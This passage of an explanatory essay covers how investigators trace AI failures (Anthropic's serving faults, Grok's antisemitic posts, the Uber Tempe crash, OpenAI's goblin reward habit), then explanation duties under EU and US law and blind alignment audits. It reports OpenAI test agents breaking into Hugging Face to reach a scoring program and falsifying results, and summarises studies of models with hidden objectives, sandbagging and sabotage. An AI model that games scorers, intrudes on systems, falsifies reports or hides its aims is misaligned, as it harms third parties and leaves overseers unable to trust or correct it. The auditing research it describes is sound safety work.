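The company's usual tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small samples would also make such a fault hard to detect. For example, if a model normally gets 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions right and the system misroutes eight of the questions, the model's score falls by only about 0.6 percentage points even if it gets all eight wrong. Chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3 points. Privacy rules also made the problem harder to find by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not reported.

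The compiler fault was the hardest to explain. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. The following August, they found that two parts of the calculation rounded numbers differently and so could rank different tokens as most likely. They had explained this problem correctly, but when they fixed it and removed the workaround, they exposed another fault that the workaround had been hiding. This fault was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

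This fault also made replay unreliable, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the fault on the specialised chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. That is much stronger evidence of the cause than a rise in complaints that coincides with a software change.

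The evidence is weaker for some of the models. On 9 September, Anthropic stated that a fault had affected some requests to both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, in a notice that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2025). Eight days later, the postmortem confirmed the compiler fault only for Haiku 3.5. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

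So Anthropic could repair Sonnet 4 without knowing whether the compiler had degraded its answers. Someone who got a bad answer from that model on 27 August may never find out why, because any of the three faults might have caused it, or the model might have made an ordinary mistake.

### Removing instructions from Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days, its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that feeds the model, in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours.

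According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had introduced "deprecated code", meaning code it no longer intended to use, which made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI used ablation to find out which instructions mattered, removing parts of them and watching whether the behaviour stopped. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the lines that xAI blamed, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post.

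Ablation works well for instructions because an engineer can delete a line and rerun the same prompts within minutes, with no retraining. But if two lines were each enough to produce the offensive replies, deleting one at a time would miss both, as with the man's warning flags under the "either" rule. xAI named the lines it held responsible but didn't report how often offensive replies occurred with and without each one, so readers can't tell whether a line was necessary or just made such replies more common.

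Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If xAI left that sentence in place during all its tests, it couldn't learn whether the old code alone would have caused the same trouble. The historian Angus Johnston disputed that users' posts had manipulated Grok, calling xAI's explanation "easily falsified". If Grok made offensive remarks in conversations with no extremist posts to copy, the explanation is at least incomplete.

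xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This is reasonable if it means that the company had not retrained the model. Instructions can only work through a model, though, and another model might have read the same lines and posts without praising Hitler. The update may explain why Grok behaved differently on 8 July than it had a week earlier, but it doesn't explain why Grok was capable of responding to those instructions in that way.

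### A detailed log of a fatal crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board had a precise record of the critical seconds from the system's log and a video of the operator in the driver's seat. Uber expected the system to have limitations and relied on the operator to intervene.

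NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away at 45 miles an hour. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 1.2 seconds before impact it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely and avoid her.

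The changing labels help to explain why the system did not predict her path. It forecast an object's path from its earlier movements, but discarded those movements whenever the object's label changed. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once a crash was unavoidable, the design prevented emergency braking that might have made it less severe. People had written these rules, so investigators could read them and work out what followed from each label.

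The log records the labels the classifier chose, much as the lender's log records refusals, but not which features of the scene led to them. An engineer could look for those features by running the classifier on the recorded sensor data with parts of the scene altered, for example with the bicycle removed. Even the sequence of labels caused some confusion, as Smart Cities Dive listed "pedestrian" among them although the NTSB found that the system never correctly classified her as one.

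The NTSB didn't need to explain the classifier to conclude that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, among other factors. Uber had disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

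The crash might also not have happened if the system had recognised Herzberg at once, so by the but-for test the wrong labels could be a cause, along with the operator's distraction. The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so it had good reason to focus on what Uber and regulators could change. An engineer trying to improve the classifier would need to know why it mislabelled her, which the NTSB's findings don't explain.

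### Inferring what agents wanted

Records of what language-model agents did often include the agents' reasoning, so investigators can look for a motive as well as a sequence of actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days.

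METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made errors, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive.

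The records were also incomplete. METR estimated that they covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. At least 96 transcripts contained results that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

An obvious guess is that agents that break into another company's systems during a test want to steal the answers. METR concluded instead that the attack seemed primarily motivated by a desire to understand the program that would score their work. To investigate this, its analysis agents tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

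| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the tags alone can't show which motive was decisive. The analysis agents also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was the scoring program for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. METR cautioned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had not had time to inspect the classifications carefully. The sample also excludes the agents that had begun the attack several hours earlier, whose motives might have differed.

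Nearly all the agents sampled seem to have been interested in the scoring program. It's less certain that this interest mattered more to them than finding solutions. The agents' written reasoning supports the first conclusion, since they were planning a long operation that would have been hard to carry out without writing anything down. But as the experiments with hints showed, a model's stated reasons can omit something that influenced it.

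One way to test the motive would be to tell the agents how the scoring program worked and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't run this test on it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model may be sensible after an attack, but it prevents the most direct check on the explanation.

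METR's remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR did not test this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

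### A habit traced to a reward

OpenAI had already traced a much less dangerous behaviour in ChatGPT to the model's training. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, staff counted certain words in ChatGPT's responses and found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common, which nobody had intended. The increase did not seem especially alarming, but OpenAI looked for the cause after both words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

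OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports, as a first clue, that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was concentrated among users who had selected its "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin", making such mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. A habit picked up from an internet fashion would probably have spread more evenly.

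The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the mentions of goblins. To find out whether training had encouraged them, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

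Using the same tasks rules out the possibility that some tasks both invited more goblins and earned higher rewards. The responses might still have differed in other ways. For example, those with goblins may also have contained more jokes, and the signal might have been rewarding the jokes. OpenAI could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" in each response and scoring it again. The distinction matters little for fixing the habit, since rewarding jokes that contained goblins would also have encouraged goblins.

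The creatures also appeared when nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality, which was harder to explain. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. It inferred that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Some of the model's responses could also become examples for later training, which would reinforce the habit. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many that contained the creatures' names.

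This explanation is plausible, but another change during training could have increased mentions of goblins in both settings. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would be a better test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. The drop shows that the personality had been producing many of the mentions, but it doesn't show that the reward caused those elsewhere.

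OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a future model rarely mentions goblins, OpenAI may not know which of these measures worked. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

### What helped investigators find a cause

The six investigations differed in what their investigators could see, how many things had changed at once and what anyone could rerun:

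| Case | Records | Changes at about the same time | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Many test results, but none specifically for sycophancy | At least three in one update | Retraining without each change was possible in principle; OpenAI reported none |
| Claude | Complaints and server data, with limited access to conversations | Three faults and a change in server traffic | Engineers reproduced the compiler fault, but not on Sonnet 4 |
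| Grok | Posts and instructions | At least two changes to instructions within days | Quick tests with instructions removed |
| Uber crash | Detailed log and video | One journey, with several safeguards missing or ineffective | Simulation, but not the original drive |
| Hugging Face | Huge, incomplete and partly falsified | Many agents influencing one another | No access to the main model |
| Goblins | Word counts, training responses and reward scores | Many adjustments during training | Comparisons of responses to the same task |

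The amount of recorded material doesn't explain which searches succeeded. METR had far more text than xAI needed to test its instructions, but it couldn't change anything and rerun the main model. The Tempe log recorded times and labels precisely, but investigators would have needed further tests to explain the classifier. In the goblin case, the most helpful step was comparing how one reward scored different responses to the same task.

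That comparison was possible even though OpenAI had changed many other things between models. The effects of simultaneous changes are much harder to separate when the available evidence covers only the combined result, as it did for the GPT-4o update. It also helped that mentions of goblins are easy to count. Sycophancy is harder to measure because someone first has to decide when agreement is excessive.

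These cases can't show how often developers find the causes of their failures, because companies usually choose which investigations to publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it doesn't typically share so much technical detail. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account of the sycophantic update "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one. A company can also publish a harmless story about goblins more easily than an unexplained failure that might expose it to lawsuits.

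Outside investigators don't entirely solve this problem. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it withheld some context about how the main model had been trained and used. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB investigates under a mandate from Congress, so it didn't need an invitation from Uber to investigate the Tempe crash.

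## What the law asks to have explained, and the comparison with human decisions

The woman who was refused a loan can't call on federal investigators, so what she learns about the refusal depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. The lender has duties both before and after it decides. Retraining the model hardly affects some of these duties, but it makes others very hard to meet unless the lender keeps a copy of each model.

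### Duties before a decision

If the woman lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about her by computer alone. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, traces this right to Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to give the information when it collects someone's data, or soon after it gets the data from another source, which is usually before any decision. Article 15 lets people ask for the information at any time. Article 22 restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, generally lets people contest the result and have a human step in.

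In March the lender could tell the woman that its model weighs income against debt and that a low score leads to refusal. This would still be true after the April retraining, because it leaves out the weights, which are the part that changed. A lender whose system changes can therefore easily meet a duty to give this kind of general account. It would have to revise the account only if it added a new kind of information, such as its assistant's notes on customers.

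The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like the safety rules for machinery. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including judging creditworthiness, and providers must assess systems for these uses against a list of requirements before release. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains when a provider must repeat the assessment. (CERRE is a research centre in Brussels, and the series that includes this paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) A new assessment is needed after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning may change without a new assessment in ways the provider determined and documented beforehand.

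Suppose the lender's plan allows monthly retraining to move the weight on income between 0.4 and 0.5 and the weight on debt share between 0.8 and 0.9. The April retraining stays within these limits, so the lender doesn't need a new assessment. But within the same limits, the woman's score could be anywhere from 42.2 to 50, and she needs 45. Even if the lender published its plan and followed it exactly, she couldn't tell whether she would get the loan. She would learn more from a narrower plan, but the lender would have less room to correct its model. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment.

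American law has a similar arrangement for medical software. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a product. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

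A plan can guarantee a product's average performance and still permit a change that makes it worse for some patients. For example, a plan for software that warns doctors of sepsis might permit retraining as long as the software still catches 90 of every 100 cases. Suppose that, of the same 100 cases, the old version catches 90 and the new one catches 93. The new version catches six cases that the old one missed, but it misses three that the old one caught. The update complies with the plan and helps patients overall, even though those three patients are worse off.

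A plan also covers only one product, but products may interact. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from another vendor, uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates improve. But the second vendor tested its system with the old estimates, so its alarms may now be less reliable. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed. The hospital could check for this by testing the two systems together after each update, which neither vendor can easily do alone.

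Article 15 of the AI Act also covers feedback loops. It requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. To reduce this risk, a lender might approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse, and record whether they repay. The lender could do this without being able to forecast the loop.

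### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The rules on feedback loops don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems:

| Systems | Main high-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
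| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date above |

The last row gives companies a reason not to redesign old systems. A lender whose model is in use before December 2027 could stay outside these rules as long as it makes no significant change to the model's design. It isn't clear whether monthly retraining is such a change. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. That term excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment, but an older system never had one.

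### Duties after a decision

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of a decision a company has already made. Wachter and colleagues drew up their grid of explanations to address this dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of it in February 2025, in *Case C‑203/22*. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check had worked, and Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell her, partly because it considered the method a trade secret.

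The court decided that people in her position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula wouldn't count as an explanation, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

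The words "actually applied" are important for a system that changes. If the woman with the loan complains in September, a description of the September model won't be enough. The court had in mind the kind of answer that tells her a debt share of 26 per cent would have passed in May, but the lender needs its snapshot of the May model to establish that.

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer reads the score and then decides, the woman may have to rely on the AI Act instead. The current wording of its *Article 86*, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies to most of the listed high-risk uses, and only where no other EU law already provides it.

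The starting date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it before then.

How much Article 86 requires is also debatable. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that the court's reading of "meaningful" should apply here too, because both laws use the word. BEUC also wants explanations to be detailed enough for people to spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This advocate's reading would require a great deal, because an explanation of one refusal seldom reveals whether the training data were biased.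 Detecting such bias usually requires comparing many applicants.

The Act's record-keeping rules will help, but less than they might appear to. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, though even a complete log can't replace a snapshot of the model. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, so if the woman complains in September about a refusal in May, the log should still exist, but by December it may not.

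The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2022 and 2023 stressed that this includes complex algorithms, but the duty comes from the Act itself. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It can either give its reasons then or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to reply. The lender may have retrained its model by then, but it can easily prepare for this by saving the reasons when it scores the application.

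The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to reflect factors that the lender actually considered or scored. But it allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons, such as picking the factors on which the woman scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below people who only just passed. With the averages from the SHAP example, the first method puts her income ahead of her debts. Suppose people who only just passed earn $50,000 and have a debt share of 27 per cent. On the May scorecard, she is 0.8 points below them for income and 2.7 for debt, so the second method puts debt first. Both rankings are accurate, but she might respond to them differently.

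The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. That makes the duty easy to meet, but the man with two warning flags couldn't learn from a list of factors whether he needed to clear one or both.

Douglas argues that tools such as SHAP and LIME are too unreliable to support an appeal, and that the law should therefore allow full automation only with interpretable models. The tests of those tools justify some of his doubts. But for contesting a past decision, whether the lender has kept the model matters at least as much as whether the model is interpretable. Both of the lender's scorecards are interpretable, yet this won't help the woman if the lender has overwritten the May weights. A lender with a snapshot of an opaque model can still rerun her application with a lower debt share.

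Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit comes after some decisions and before others. A system that changes every month goes through about 12 versions between audits, and an auditor can examine the earlier versions only if the company has kept them.

### Proving causation in court

Someone who sues for compensation usually has to prove that a fault or defect caused the harm. American and English civil courts generally require them to show that this is more likely than not.

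Suppose a patient sues because the new version of the sepsis software missed his case. The old version missed 10 cases in every 100, and the new one misses seven. These totals don't show how many of the seven the old version would have caught, so the update could have caused all of those misses or none. The statistics about Ann's aspirin left a similar gap. But the manufacturer can run the old version on each patient's records, and suppose this shows that it would have caught three of the seven. If the patient is one of those three, he has strong evidence that the update caused the software to miss his case.

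The patient could prove exactly what the update did in his case and still lose. He also has to show that doctors would have acted on a warning and that treatment would have helped him, and rerunning the software can't establish either. The manufacturer may also argue that software isn't defective if it catches more cases than before.

He may also have trouble getting the old version, since the manufacturer has it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company fails to disclose evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that each thing presumed is likely. The company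 can try to rebut these presumptions. A manufacturer that has deleted the old version can't disclose it, but the rule on excessive difficulty may then help the patient. Manufacturers also can't escape liability merely because a defect arose after the sale, if it came from a software update under their control.

None of this helps the woman with the loan, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law that would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw it. The woman could claim compensation under the GDPR for a breach that caused her loss. But if the breach was the lender's failure in September to explain its decision, it can't have caused the refusal in May.

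### Do people explain themselves any better?

Some philosophers, including Zerilli and colleagues in 2019, argue that critics of AI demand more transparency from software than from people. If someone asks a loan officer why she refused an applicant, she gives practical reasons, such as that his debts were too high. She can't describe what happened in her brain, and her reasons may be a rationalisation after the fact. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises the argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if that is so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

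Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that some situations call for a higher standard. When a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail, practical reasons won't explain what went wrong, and someone has to look at how it works. The compiler fault at Anthropic is an example, since no account of Claude's reasons for choosing a word could have revealed that the software had dropped the most likely one. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive scrutiny, while machines don't. This would justify looking further into a machine even if it were no more opaque than a person.

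The argument about malfunctions applies mainly to engineers and investigators. It doesn't show that every applicant needs an explanation of the model's inner workings. If the lender's model is working as intended, the woman may want nothing more than an accurate statement that her debts were too high.

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but disputes the second premise. He thinks the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make. His examples range from an AI that turns the universe into paper clips to a system that discovers new forms of discrimination and hides them behind plausible reasons.

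Hill offers no measurements to show that people are stable and uniform, and there is some reason to doubt it. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman and colleagues, is about unexplained variation in human judgments, and two loan officers may well disagree about the woman. But Hill's argument only requires people to be more stable and uniform than opaque AI. He grants that if there were one kind of opaque AI, which changed slowly and had been observed for a long time, there might be no relevant difference between it and a human decider. On his reasoning, a lender that retrains its model every month should have to explain more than one that has used the same model for ten years.

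### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think both sides are asking for the wrong thing. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for a disease has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because he could get tested by his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Tools such as SHAP are meant to provide something like a motivating reason, but Babic and colleagues think they fail to do so. They argue that people affected by an automated decision should get a normative reason instead.

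Babic and colleagues compare justifying a model's decision to an appeal in court. An appeal judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to find out what actually motivated the trial judge. In the same way, a hospital could defend a patient's place in the queue for a kidney by pointing to his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the fairness of the process, without explaining the network that ranked him. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

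This works well for judging a policy, but less well for deciding whether the policy applied to a particular person. The lender might have an excellent justification for refusing people who spend 30 per cent of their income on debts. If a faulty data feed had raised the woman's figure from 20 per cent to 30, that justification would be sound but irrelevant to her. To tell whether the lender's reason fitted her case, she would need to know what data the model received and how it responded. Babic and colleagues want justifications to cover the process as well as the outcome, so they could accept this, but they would then need some of the explanation they hoped to do without.

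Babic and colleagues also consider a decision-maker that changes its rationale. In their example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that most of them are white. It then switches to treating the poorest, most of whom are black. The final totals are balanced, but the process still seems objectionable because the rationale changed halfway through. They think the hospital should at least disclose the switch and its reason, which may need a justification of its own.

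The lender's case is harder because nobody decided in April to be stricter about debt. The training program changed the weights after processing new repayment records. The lender can justify its policy of retraining, for instance by showing that newer models predict defaults better. But unless it compares the models, it may not know that its treatment of people like the woman has changed.

### When the decider changes before the review

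The comparison with an appeal depends on the trial record staying the same. An appeal judge can review a decision from May in September because she has the evidence and reasons from May. If the lender has overwritten its model and kept no reasons, she would have nothing comparable to review.

Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software upgrades to the continuing education required of professionals. Such upgrades seem a reasonable way to reduce bias, but retraining a model can erase the version that made an earlier decision. The new version may produce a plausible account of that decision, but it has no memory of making it. A loan officer who takes a course, by contrast, usually remembers something of her earlier decisions, and a colleague can ask her about them.

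A loan officer's habits in September are also some evidence of her habits in May, since people rarely change completely over a summer, but the lender's September model is much weaker evidence about its May model if the weights have changed several times in between. This is Hill's point about stability, and it is stronger here than in his own examples because it doesn't depend on strange or dangerous goals.

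If the lender has kept a snapshot of its model, the model's decision is easier to test than a loan officer's. The lender can run the same application through its May model with a lower debt share and see whether it is approved. It can't do this with a loan officer, because nobody can restore her to her state of mind in May.

So there is a good argument for a double standard in record-keeping, even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that people are just as opaque. A lender can keep the old version of a scoring model at little cost, which would let the woman check the lender's reasons, while no comparable record of a loan officer exists. The argument is weaker for a system that consults other companies' software or the live internet, because the lender may be unable to preserve everything that influenced the decision. A reviewer might then have to rely on logs and stated reasons, much as she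 would with a person.

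## What an auditor can establish

A lender that keeps its May model can check its own reasons for refusing the woman, but it has a stake in the result, and she can't run the check herself. An independent auditor could do it for her. What the auditor can establish depends on which records the lender kept, how much of the system the auditor is allowed to examine, and the specific claim someone has made about it.

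### Audits with a known answer

In an ordinary audit nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can tell how often auditors get it wrong. Blind audits avoid this problem because researchers train a model to have a particular fault, then ask people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of a language model trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. The model learned to exploit these supposed flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes that didn't need it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it. The three that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

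This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. A better comparison would need many teams, and no team can play again once it knows the answer. AI agents can repeat the game because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and that running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were key to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a different one.

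Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and trained each one into four models by different methods. An agent investigated each of the 56 models and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. Every agent could chat with the model, and most also had one extra tool. These are some of the results:

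| Extra tool | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |
| A second model that writes varied passages for the first to continue | 58.0 |

Two of these tools made the agent worse. The one meant to make models honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time on false leads. Agents also ignored useful tools, or had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. When summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for flattery. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged across all tools, agents succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest training method and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. Nobody knows which method produces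 faults most like those that arise by accident.

Human auditors can notice evidence that automated summaries lose. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher an automated agent's reports on five models, three of which they had trained to openly damage Anthropic's work. He classified all five correctly within two hours, although the agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

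Auditors do much worse when someone is trying to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which a team had to tell which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly without permission to train the models and two with it, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

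False alarms are a further problem if real faults are rare. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, found that 25 people with AI assistants were not significantly better than chance at telling flawed research from sound research. The human auditors fully identified 17 per cent of the planted flaws, compared with 32 per cent for the best AI system. At one cut-off, they flagged 51 per cent of the flawed cases and 31 per cent of the sound ones. If 100 of 10,000 cases were flawed, auditors would at these rates flag 51 flawed cases and 3,069 sound ones.

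Naming a fault is also easier than finding its cause. An agent can succeed in AuditBench by reporting that a model flatters people, without working out which training examples caused this.

### Which version made the decision

An auditor needs more than a model's name even to establish that the May model refused the woman. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical customer who follows mortgage advice from a bank's AI assistant, after which the bank decides that the product is unsuitable for him. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it was using, which customers were getting the new release, and who had approved it. Companies often scatter these facts across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

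Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological audit trail, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, that would record approvals and exceptions alongside technical changes. This would add to what a snapshot provides, because replaying one can show what a model did but not who decided to release it or which warnings they had seen.

An audit trail is weak evidence if the company can rewrite it unnoticed. Engineers prevent this with a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one character gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

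Suppose each monthly entry in the lender's log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the May entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the June entry. The lender could cover this up by recalculating the hash in every later entry, so someone outside the company, such as a regulator, needs to hold a copy of a recent hash.

The hashes show that nobody has changed the log, but the log may have been wrong from the start. An auditor can test it by choosing 300 past decisions at random and replaying each one on the model version recorded in the log. If the log were wrong about 1 per cent of decisions, the sample would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. Comparing scores is a stricter test than comparing verdicts, because different versions can reach the same verdict. The May and August models would both refuse the woman's May application, but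 with scores of 42.2 and 39.2.

An auditor who samples the log cannot find decisions that the lender left out of it. One remedy is to print the hash of the log entry on each refusal letter. If the entry later goes missing, the applicant has evidence that it existed.

### Promises fixed in advance

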